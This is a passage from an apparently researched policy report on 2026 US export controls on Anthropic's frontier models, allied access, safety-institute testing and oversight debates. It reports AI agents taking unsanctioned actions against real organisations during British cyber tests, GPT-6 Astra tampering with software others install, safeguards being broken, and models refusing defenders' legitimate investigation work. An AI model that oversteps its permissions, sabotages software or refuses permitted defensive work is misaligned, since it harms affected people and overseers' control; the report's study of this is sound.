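But a customer who uses Fable 5 from Toronto sends a request to an American server and gets back an answer, while the model's weights and code stay on the server. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had told companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet in this way was not an export. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January to give the department power over remote access to controlled technology, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

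Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares the models with ordinary software. American rules treat showing a foreigner a program's human-readable source code as a deemed export. They don't apply the same treatment to the finished program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it. A user of Fable 5 receives even less than the finished program.

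The government could argue that enough remote use can transfer some of a model's abilities. Chinese developers have asked American models huge numbers of questions and used the answers to train their own, a process called distillation. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that some answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contain information needed to build tools for a cyberattack. This would support controls on dangerous answers. To justify a ban on every answer, including a recipe or a translation, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which was the point in dispute.

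The order's scope is harder to defend. The regulation on military intelligence covers a short list of countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreigner, including British civil servants and Japanese nurses. Commerce could argue that Anthropic could not tell which of its customers worked for Chinese intelligence, so a narrower ban would have been easy to evade. But a ban based on nationality has much the same weakness, because a foreign agent can recruit an American or use a stolen American account.

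Legion LegalTech, an American start-up that builds software for lawyers and has employees in Canada, took these questions to court on 23 June. It argued that the department had exceeded its legal powers, and that the model and its answers were informational materials, which a separate American sanctions law protects from some controls. The company dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a page from the law firm that represented it. No court ruled on whether remote use of a model is an export, so Commerce could still send a similar letter. Mayer Brown warned that the same reasoning might extend to other American cloud services, such as tools for finding security flaws.

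### What the leaders adopted at Évian

The G7 summit opened in Évian-les-Bains three days after the letter. The leaders adopted nine statements, on subjects including cancer, Ebola, critical minerals, drug trafficking and protecting children online, but none was about AI alone. Macron (2026) lists all nine in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*.

The G7 leaders dealt with frontier models in a single paragraph of their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth*. They asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss AI's opportunities and risks with financial supervisors, international financial institutions and technology companies. They also asked the G7's cyber expert group, which works on the security of the financial system, to "enhance information sharing and identify best practices" where appropriate, and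 encouraged more dialogue between cybersecurity agencies and institutions in existing G7 groups.

Starting with finance made sense because banks in all seven countries use similar software and depend on one another for payments, so a successful attack on one could quickly affect the rest. The officials also already knew each other. But the leaders set no deadline, promised no one access to a model and did not mention the American ban. They called on all countries to avoid arbitrary export restrictions only in the context of energy.

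Bitter also quotes a commitment to "impartial evaluations and common standards in assessments methodologies" for AI models and algorithmic systems. This sounds closer to an agreement on testing frontier models, but the words are not in the growth statement, and Bitter does not name the text they come from. If they come from the statement on children, for example, they might apply mainly to social media algorithms. It would be unwise to treat them as a commitment to test models such as Mythos until their context is clear.

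### The lunch with the AI companies

The leaders discussed AI at a working lunch on 17 June, the last day of the summit. Trump brought Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Lutnick, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). India, Brazil, South Korea, Kenya and Egypt took part in summit sessions as partners. The executives at the lunch included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Alexandr Wang of Meta and the heads of smaller companies from the other G7 countries. Bitter notes that it was the first time founders and chief executives of several AI companies had joined a G7 working session.

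Macron told reporters afterwards that a group of democracies would build a platform to set common standards and share what they learned about cybersecurity threats, and that ministers would meet in September to finish the work. He wanted to keep frontier models from authoritarian governments and criminals, but said "the answer cannot be a lack of cooperation between democracies". Macron said the leaders had agreed on the platform, but he was speaking as the host, and none of the adopted statements he listed set it up. His account is therefore weaker evidence of an agreement than a text that Trump had approved would be.

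The talks about "trusted partners" are less certain still. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) relied on three unnamed diplomatic sources. One said that several delegates had raised the idea with the Americans, mainly Lutnick, around the opening dinner. The proposed scheme would exempt a limited number of partners from the ban on access by foreigners. Another source said the partners could be countries or companies.

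If the trusted partners were countries, the Japanese government could presumably decide which of its banks and hospitals needed the model, and a new company could qualify without asking Washington. If they were companies, the American government could approve a large Japanese bank and refuse the Japanese safety institute. A list of companies is easier for Washington to control and for an intelligence agency to check. It also gives each ally's biggest firms a reason to stay on good terms with the American government.

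News reports also disagreed about which executives had called for an American-led coalition. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) attributed the proposal to Amodei and Hassabis, based on two anonymous people who had spoken to the broadcaster CNBC about a closed meeting. Altman's proposal is better documented because OpenAI released excerpts of his remarks. According to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026), he told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," and asked for an international forum to set testing standards and provide expert analysis of risks.

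Axios' *New global order* (2026) reported that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all urged democracies to work together, and that Amodei had asked them to "resist the temptation to splinter". This suggests that Amodei wanted a common front, but it does not show who would lead it. Two weeks later, in a signed Financial Times article on 1 July, Altman called for "a US-led international forum", as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reported. The evidence that Amodei and Hassabis also called for American leadership comes only from anonymous sources.

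The proposal offered allies access to frontier models, which they badly wanted. Chris Lehane of OpenAI told reporters that common standards might help ensure continued access, according to Semafor. In his article, Altman wrote that the forum would make the technology available to countries and companies that took part and followed the rules. A government outside the forum might then lose access, which would give members a strong reason to follow the standards. The proposal would also give the companies a large say in rules they would have to follow, unless the governments brought enough expertise of their own. Brookings argued that the G7 should accept the offer of standards but make them enforceable.

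### From the partial exemption to the reversal

In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, so a French power company could not use the model, though a French engineer working for an American partner could. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* noted that Lutnick did not mention Fable 5, the safer version, which therefore remained unavailable to the public.

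On the same day OpenAI announced its next model, GPT-5.6, and released it only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The government knew who the partners were. OpenAI called this a short-term step and expected wider release within weeks. Lutnick had sent it no public order, and the voluntary system that Trump had announced on 2 June did not exist yet. But the government had just forced a competitor's best model offline, so refusing the request would have been risky. By late June, American developers faced something close to a licensing system, even though Trump had explicitly declined to create one.

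On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the method in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The government could argue that its pressure had produced a fix, while Anthropic could reply that a problem it solved in two weeks had never justified a worldwide shutdown.

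Anthropic also made several promises to the government. It would give officials earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, report serious ways round the safeguards quickly, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for judging such weaknesses. The scale would take account of:

- how much a weakness helps an attacker, compared with tools that anyone can already get
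- how many different kinds of attack it makes possible
- how much skill and effort the attacker needs
- how easily other people can find the method.

A scale like this might have prevented much of the June dispute. If Anthropic's tests were accurate, Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first question, and officials would have had an agreed reason to wait for a fix. The scale would not have helped if the two sides disagreed about the facts, so the government would still need its own testers.

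### Who got Mythos 5 back?

Reports differed on whether foreign organisations could use Mythos 5 after 30 June. Anthropic announced on 1 July that access to both models had returned, which could suggest that everyone had them again. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* linked the end of the controls to the plan for 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) presumed that the EU would regain access.

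In its longer explanation, Anthropic said more narrowly that it had restored Mythos 5 to "a set of US organizations" and was still working with the government to expand access to other partners at home and abroad. The Commission's statements are consistent with this. On 1 July Regnier was looking forward to "intensifying" talks with Anthropic about Mythos, and said that the EU could meanwhile use a cybersecurity model from OpenAI. ENISA had received only an offer of access before the ban, so the EU had no working access to regain.

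The models' names probably caused some of the confusion. Anthropic had invited the 150 organisations to use Mythos Preview, the model from April. Lutnick's order covered only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so foreign partners that already had the older model should have been able to keep using it.

| Period | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | General public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
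| 12 to 26 June | Nobody outside Anthropic | Nobody outside Anthropic |
| 26 to 30 June | Nobody outside Anthropic | Approved American organisations, including their foreign staff |
| From 1 July | General public | Approved American organisations; talks about foreign ones continue |
| By 10 September | General public | ENISA is also testing it |

### Europe negotiates and plans

In early July an EU delegation was in the United States to discuss a regular technology dialogue. According to Axios, the two sides still had to decide what it would cover, how often it would meet and how senior the officials would be. They expected it to include frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity. Regnier set one condition in advance: "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". This was a sensible precaution, since Washington had used tariffs to attack European digital rules over the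 previous year.

The EU had joined Pax Silica the week before, promising to help secure American supplies of chips and minerals while its own agency waited for access to an American model. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere told Axios that governments were deciding to work with American suppliers where they could, and added, "We'll build around what we can't." Cohere has a commercial interest in this view because it sells an alternative to American models, but Canada and the EU had both published plans along those lines in early June, before the ban.

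On 7 July, the European Commission presented an action plan on AI and cybersecurity (*Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). ENISA and the Commission will write a "blueprint" to help European public bodies and companies get access to advanced models. ENISA and the Commission's research centre will also build a secure platform for testing AI in simulated networks, so that a hospital or a power company, for example, can learn to use advanced models safely. The Commission wants a new European capacity for evaluating models to be working in 2027.

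The platform may be more useful than the blueprint. Negotiators had spent weeks on how ENISA could use Mythos securely, and a platform ready in advance would remove that delay for the next model. The blueprint is guidance that can help a European company make a good application, but it does not require Anthropic or the American government to accept the application.

The Commission also told organisations to start finding and fixing flaws with the AI they already had, including open-source models. This is good advice because many attackers use known flaws that nobody has fixed. It works less well if an attacker gets a much stronger model first. The plan also includes a competition for European developers of cybersecurity AI and help for the maintainers of important open-source software.

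### Security and predictability

On 3 August, five American senators took up the allies' complaint in a letter to the administration, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). They said its "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" was hurting American companies. They asked what standards it used to restrict a model, what legal powers it relied on and how a company could challenge a decision. They also asked how the government would avoid cutting off users in allied countries who posed no threat. In the long run, they wanted Congress to write the rules into law.

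The senators did not dispute that the strongest models could be dangerous. They cited the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models and thought the government had to act. The security case for limits is fairly strong. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. A hostile intelligence service that used it for even a few weeks might find ways into foreign networks that would keep working long after the service lost access to the model. A government that learns of such a risk can't wait for Congress to act.

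Secrecy can also be useful. If Commerce published the exact level of ability that triggers a restriction, a foreign intelligence service would learn which models were worth stealing, and a developer might design a model to score just below the limit. The allies also lost less in June than the headlines suggested, because Anthropic's older models remained available and Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few foreign organisations had probably come to depend on it.

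Still, a hospital choosing a supplier has to think about the next ten years. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a think tank in Brussels, told Chan that Europe and Canada could end up "in an extremely vulnerable position" if they lost access to advanced models. Andrea Renda, another policy researcher in Brussels, told Fortune (2026) that Washington was "inaugurating an era" in which it used AI as a weapon against its traditional allies. Renda's claim goes further than the evidence, since the ban hit American users just as hard and the government said its targets were China and Russia. But the fear of losing access does not depend on American motives, because a bank in Milan would lose the same service whether the American government wanted to punish Italy or forgot about it.

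Chatham House also objected that a ban on all foreigners shuts out foreign safety institutes and cybersecurity agencies, which are among those best placed to find a model's dangers. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Under the order of 12 June, the institute's British staff could not have used the model to check whether Amazon's finding was as serious as the Americans feared, which would have left the US government with poorer evidence.

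The senators also worried that customers who can't rely on American models might choose Chinese ones, which are cheap and which users can often run on their own computers. They pointed out that one Chinese developer's shares had roughly doubled after the ban, but this proves little because share prices move for many reasons. Their better example was Hugging Face, which used a Chinese model to investigate the break-in because the leading American models refused to help with much of the work. The models refused because of their own safeguards, which block some defenders along with attackers, and not because of the export ban. But stricter American controls could easily push developers to tighten those safeguards further.

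Much of the conflict between security and predictability seems avoidable. Commerce could have warned allied governments before the ban, as intelligence agencies often do in other emergencies, and exempted their safety institutes and cybersecurity agencies from the start. Mayer Brown suggested that the department could issue a formal export control listing the technical features that worry it, so that developers would know in advance which models might need a licence. Even Biden's AI diffusion rule gave companies four months' notice and spared America's G7 partners.

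### ENISA's tests in September

On 10 September, 104 days after the meeting in San Francisco, the Commission confirmed that Anthropic had given ENISA access to Mythos 5 and that the agency was testing it. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that ENISA could use the model only for defence. The American ban accounted for 18 of the 104 days, but it is hard to say how much of the remaining delay Washington caused, because the EU and Anthropic also had to settle their own terms.

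According to *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026), ENISA already had a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.6 by then. It also received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after the model's release on 3 September. This suggests that a developer can give a European agency early access without months of talks, at least when the developer wants to and the American government does not object.

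The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* seems to overstate the AI Act's role by presenting the tests as an early example of the law at work. The AI Office could have demanded access under its new powers, but Regnier credited "constructive collaboration with Anthropic". Those powers may have made the company more willing to agree, but the Commission has not said so. ENISA also has no power under the Act to order a change if it finds something alarming, and would have to pass its findings to the AI Office.

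By the time ENISA began its tests, Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1. The Commission said ENISA did not have it. Neither did Britain's AI Security Institute, according to an unnamed insider quoted by Techzine, although the institute had been one of the first foreign bodies to test the original Mythos.

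## 2023 to 2026: safety institutes and shared testing

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes within two days of each other in November 2023. Japan, Canada and France had set up similar bodies by the end of January 2025. The institutes kept working together after their governments fell out over regulation, but the United States did not take part in some of the joint exercises. In December 2026 it passed its most serious warning to Britain through intelligence channels that most allies cannot use.

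### How an institute tests a model

An evaluator might start by testing a model on a few hundred questions about laboratory work or software. But a model can answer these well and still fail at a task that takes hours, so institutes also give models tools and let them work alone as agents. They test models' ability to carry out cyberattacks on ranges, which the AI Security Institute in London describes as simulated networks, built by experts, with a chain of weaknesses to exploit. Its ranges have had no security staff defending them and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a model that finishes one might still fail against a well-defended company.

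Evaluators need access to a model before release, while the developer can still fix problems, and they need a version with some safeguards switched off. A model that refuses to attack a network looks harmless even if it is able to, and anyone who gets around the refusals can use its full ability.

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents had acted against real people and organisations during its testing, an incident that showed how risky such testing can be. It came from 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge. The institute attributed 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute named five possible contributing factors, including that it had disabled some of the models' safeguards and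 deliberately given the agents internet access. In October, the institute announced security changes to its tests and said that some of the work remained.

Computing power also affects the results. In one range, the institute let the strongest models use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes, in a single attempt. Models tend to get further with more tokens, so an institute that could provide only a tenth as many might report that a dangerous model was safe.

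Some tests also need secret information. To judge whether a model's advice on a nerve agent would work, an evaluator has to know the right answer, and usually only people with security clearance do. The questions must stay secret as well, or developers could train on them, deliberately or by accident.

### Money, staff and legal powers

| Body | Began work | Published resources | Can it compel a developer to cooperate? |
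|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, Britain | November 2023 | About £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff in 2025 | No |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), United States | Early 2024 | $10 million at first | No |
| AI Safety Institute, Japan | February 2024 | A small staff inside a public technology agency | No |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years, and C$50 million in the 2026 strategy | No |
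| INESIA, France | January 2025 | Staff of existing public bodies | No |
| AI Office, EU | 2024 | 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models | Yes, since August 2026 |

Britain has by far the best-funded national safety institute, but the institute has no legal right to access American models. The EU has that right but only a few dozen people to use it. Together they would make a strong regulator, but Britain has left the EU, and the institute's agreements with developers cover only the institute.

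The American centre's advantage is that it can call on the Energy Department's nuclear laboratories and the intelligence agencies, and that the developers are in its own country. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with it in August 2024. However, Trump's order of 2 June 2026 left the classified cyberattack test to the National Security Agency (NSA). A civilian institute in Tokyo or Ottawa can compare methods with Commerce officials fairly easily but would have trouble doing so with the NSA.

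INESIA mostly coordinates existing French bodies, including the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the computer science institute Inria. Germany and Italy have relied largely on the EU for this work.

### New names in London and Washington

In February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The change made the institute easier to defend in Washington, where officials regarded work on bias as political. The institute gave up little, since most of its testing already concerned weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

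The United States went further in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI and gave it a commercial and diplomatic role alongside testing. That role included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". That autumn CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which it found weaker than American ones and much more likely to obey malicious instructions.

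The finding may well be right, and CAISI explained its methods. But allied governments have reason to ask whether an agency ordered to promote American AI would publish an equally unflattering result about OpenAI. This makes the British institute's reports on American models useful to outsiders beyond their technical content.

### The network's joint tests

Ten governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. They were the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, France, the EU, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The network could not bind its members and focused on making their tests comparable.

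In their first joint exercise, British, American and Singaporean evaluators ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1. They checked its general knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts that were not in a text it had been given. Small differences in how each team ran the tests produced different scores. This finding mattered because governments cannot set a common safety limit if the score depends on who runs the test.

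The second exercise tested two open-weight models in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. Evaluators translated more than 6,000 prompts designed to get the models to reveal private data, help with violent or non-violent crime, infringe copyright or abandon their safeguards. People and another AI model graded the answers, and their grades sometimes differed. Safety varied with the language and the type of harm. Developers and the American government could miss safety failures in other languages if they test mainly in English.

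The third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents. One group looked at fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and another looked at cyberattacks. The institutes wanted to learn how to run such tests more than to rank the models, so the results do not show which agents are safest.

The United States helped to lead the first exercise but was the only one of the ten members that didn't take part in the second and third. Its absence is less damaging than it looks, because the American and British institutes also worked together directly. In late 2024 they had tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. But the network was one of the few places where Canada or Japan might have heard an American evaluator explain how a frontier model behaved.

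In December 2025 the network dropped the word "safety" too and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain taking over as coordinator. The new name describes the work accurately, and it probably makes membership easier for an American administration that dislikes talk of safety. But it also narrows the network's purpose, since measurement doesn't commit anyone to act on the results.

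### What Britain found in American models

By the end of 2025 the British institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems. It found ways around the safeguards of every system it tried to break, but some systems were becoming harder to break. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a general method of extracting dangerous biological advice from one model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

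AI models' cyberattack skills improved faster than the institute expected. It measures these skills by the length of the tasks a model can reliably complete, based on how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The revision raised the implied yearly growth in task length from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. The models that followed in April exceeded even the faster trend.

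One of them was Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish a simulated attack on a company network called "The Last Ones". According to the AI Security Institute, the model completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second to finish. The institute thinks such skills are increasingly a by-product of models getting better at programming and working independently. If so, a developer cannot prevent them just by not training a model to hack.

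In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same range in six of ten attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The institute had no unsolved ranges left and needed a harder one.

The AI Security Institute built "Zero Energy", a simulated company network. Security specialists had reviewed the network, and nobody had deliberately left a way in. On 1 December 2026, the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported on three OpenAI models.

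| Model | Result on Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every run |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in 11 runs; a technical fault stopped the twelfth |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs |

The run counts come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). With only twelve runs, a perfect score would not be surprising for a model whose true success rate was 80 or 90 percent, but chance cannot explain the gap between Sol and the two Astra models. OpenAI had announced GPT-5.6 only in June. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

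The conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, that its cyber safeguards were off and that no security team was watching. A member of the public could not expect the same result against a real company. But the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, so attackers could afford many failed attempts if a similar model leaked without its safeguards.

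The institute has also studied what models do without being asked. In September it found that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra tampered with software that other people would install, without authorisation and more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Better safeguards against malicious users would not solve this problem.

### Did Anthropic withhold Mythos 5.1?

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026. About ten days later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not let the British institute test the model before release, although comparable American organisations had received it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* and Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, repeated the account, but both relied on the Financial Times's reporting and do not independently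 confirm it. The Next Web said in *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* that it had not verified the story.

Even so, the report is probably true. The newspaper named its reporters, its sources were close to the institute and the British government, and Anthropic offered no explanation, though it could easily have said that the institute had the model.

The reason is much less clear. British officials feared that American developers were turning protectionist to please the Trump administration. A more ordinary possibility is that a developer reasonably wanted to see the institute's security changes before handing over a stronger model. Mythos 5 had taken most of the unsanctioned actions in the institute's July tests, and the institute did not publish those changes until October. Nobody has confirmed either explanation.

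The December results on the Astra models show that American developers had not cut Britain off altogether, since OpenAI still supplied a version of its strongest public model without cyber safeguards. But the best-funded institute among America's allies could lose early access to a model if one company decided to withhold it, and the institute had no legal way to object.

### What companies report to the OECD

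In February 2025 the OECD launched its reporting scheme for the Hiroshima code. Companies answer a common set of questions about how they follow the code, and the OECD publishes the answers so that people can compare them.

Twenty organisations had submitted reports by the first publication that April. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as Japanese companies such as NTT, Fujitsu and SoftBank, reflecting Japan's role in championing the scheme. The list also included a Korean preparatory school, but not Meta, Mistral or Cohere.

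The reports make it easier to see which companies have policies on matters such as reporting incidents, but they are poor evidence that the policies work. The OECD does not inspect the models, and a company can describe a careful test without revealing that its model failed. An institute could use a report to decide what to ask a company next, but it would need the company to be willing to answer.

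### The science reports and the United Nations

The *International AI Safety Report* collects evidence for governments that cannot test models themselves. The first full edition came out in January 2025 with support from all G7 countries. Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the EU nominated advisers for the second, published in February 2026, as did China, but the United States declined to back it.

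American researchers and companies still supplied much of the evidence, so without the US government's endorsement the report lost more political influence than knowledge. An Italian minister can use it to explain why a risk is serious, but can no longer tell the Americans that their own government endorsed the analysis.

The United States was more hostile to the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed to create a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. When the Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, including China and America's allies in Europe and Asia. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

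The United States raised the same objection to the first dialogue, planned for Geneva in July 2026. Kratsios had told the UN in September 2025 that his government rejected global governance of AI, and he later repeated this in New Delhi. The dialogue has no power over the governments that attend, which are there to exchange views, but American officials seem to have feared that it would gradually begin to produce rules. Their allies worried more about having nowhere to discuss AI with China and developing countries.

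### Who heard about the encryption weaknesses?

Encryption protects bank transfers, private messages and military orders by relying on mathematical problems that nobody can solve fast enough to be useful. A large quantum computer could one day break the most common methods, so governments were already replacing them with post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics. In late 2026, AI gave governments another reason to make the switch quickly.

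Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some existing methods while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement on 5 December, the two companies said they had promptly told the US government (Anthropic, 2026). They did not name the methods or say when they had found the weaknesses.

| Date | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| "Recent months" | Anthropic and OpenAI find the weaknesses and tell the US government |
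| By 2 December | Large American technology companies receive private briefings |
| 2 December | American agencies warn the public, without details |
| By 3 December | Britain's NCSC has learned of the discovery through classified channels |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that they made the discoveries |

The first public warning was confusing. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that three American agencies said the discoveries were not "an immediate and widespread threat", while the NSA told the most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. The two messages are compatible, because a spy can record encrypted traffic now and read it years later. But Anthropic had also published a theoretical attack on the new post-quantum methods that week, and many people assumed this had prompted the warning.

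Eight companies backed the call, including Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Matthew Prince of Cloudflare, which protects and delivers a large share of the world's websites, was the most direct: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it’s a big deal" (Political Wire, *Eight Tech Giants Make Urgent AI Encryption Warning*, 2026). The briefings made sense because a few companies can upgrade the encryption of billions of users, including Europeans. They also meant that some American executives knew more than allied ministers.

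British and Australian agencies joined the call for a faster switch to post-quantum cryptography (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to Anthropic's published attack. He referred questions about the discoverer's identity to the NSA (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). An agency normally needs an ally's permission to pass on that ally's secret information, so Britain probably could not have briefed the French or the Germans on its own.

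The rest of Europe appears to have known much less. EU countries complained that the United States was not giving them full information, and their officials had to reassure the public with few reliable facts, according to a Politico report summarised in Зеркало.az's *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (2026). The European Commission said it shared the American concern, and German officials considered shortening their deadlines, according to Claessens's *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* (2026). Germany's cybersecurity agency recommended a quick and thorough switch to quantum-safe cryptography (*BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie* (2026)).

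France's notice of 4 December drew on recent publications. ANSSI explained that Anthropic's published attack would take more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, far more than the number of electrons in the universe, and so had no immediate practical effect. It recommended combining old and new encryption, so that a message stays secret as long as either method remains unbroken. An agency without the secret information would write this, but one sworn to secrecy might too, so the notice does not settle whether Washington had briefed Paris.

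There are good reasons to tell few people. Every extra recipient makes a leak more likely, and the name of a weak method would help a hostile laboratory work out where to look. The allies could act without the details because the remedy was the same for everyone. Britain kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems, which suggests that even a government with more information did not think it had to start again.

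But a bank with hundreds of systems cannot replace them all at once and would like to know which to replace first. The secrecy also creates a problem between allies. Whitehouse expected the weaknesses to remain "the domain of national security", meaning that only governments, and not criminals, could exploit them. The laboratories had told the NSA that they could plausibly break encryption with more computing power, according to an Axios report summarised in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026). The NSA protects American networks and also spies on foreign ones, sometimes including those of allies. A European government that does not know which of its systems are weak therefore has to trust the NSA, the agency best placed to read them.

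According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), by 5 December the White House and the two companies were coordinating their statements to calm the public. They had still not said which methods were weak, whether an attack would need a quantum computer, or when the NSA first knew. Nor had they said whether Canada, Japan, France, Germany or Italy received the same classified warning as Britain. Canada is the most likely of the five to have been told, because it belongs to the same intelligence alliance as Britain and Australia.

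## September to December 2026: Washington and its allies turn to oversight of frontier AI

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging rival AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, supported him the same day. By early December the president of the European Commission had also endorsed pacing, six American companies had promised the White House to hire outside auditors, and Britain had proposed an international agreement to keep AI under human control.

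### The companies ask to slow down

Much of the worry was about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the research that produces stronger AI. If each model speeds up work on its successor, people have less time to test each one.

Amodei had proposed three steps, which Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sums up:

- Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, with access like an employee's.
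- Democratic governments and the industry would govern the pace of AI together.
- The United States would seek coordination with China on safety, while keeping its export controls.

Outside testers usually get a nearly finished model for a few weeks, but an evaluator inside the company could watch the training and learn about a dangerous model that the company never planned to sell. Anthropic committed to this arrangement without waiting for its competitors.

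The second step could violate antitrust law. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to delay their next models, a court might treat them as a cartel because customers would wait longer for better products. Amodei therefore wanted the companies to ask Washington for an exemption, as Stanciuc reported in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (2026). He did not want a complete halt, which he considers infeasible. He also considers it undesirable because an authoritarian state might then build the strongest AI first.

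Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, arguing on 15 September that competition already gives companies a reason to build safely. Competition does discourage some failures, since a company whose AI agent deletes its customers' files will lose customers. But it does little to protect those who never bought the product, such as a hospital that criminals use the AI to attack.

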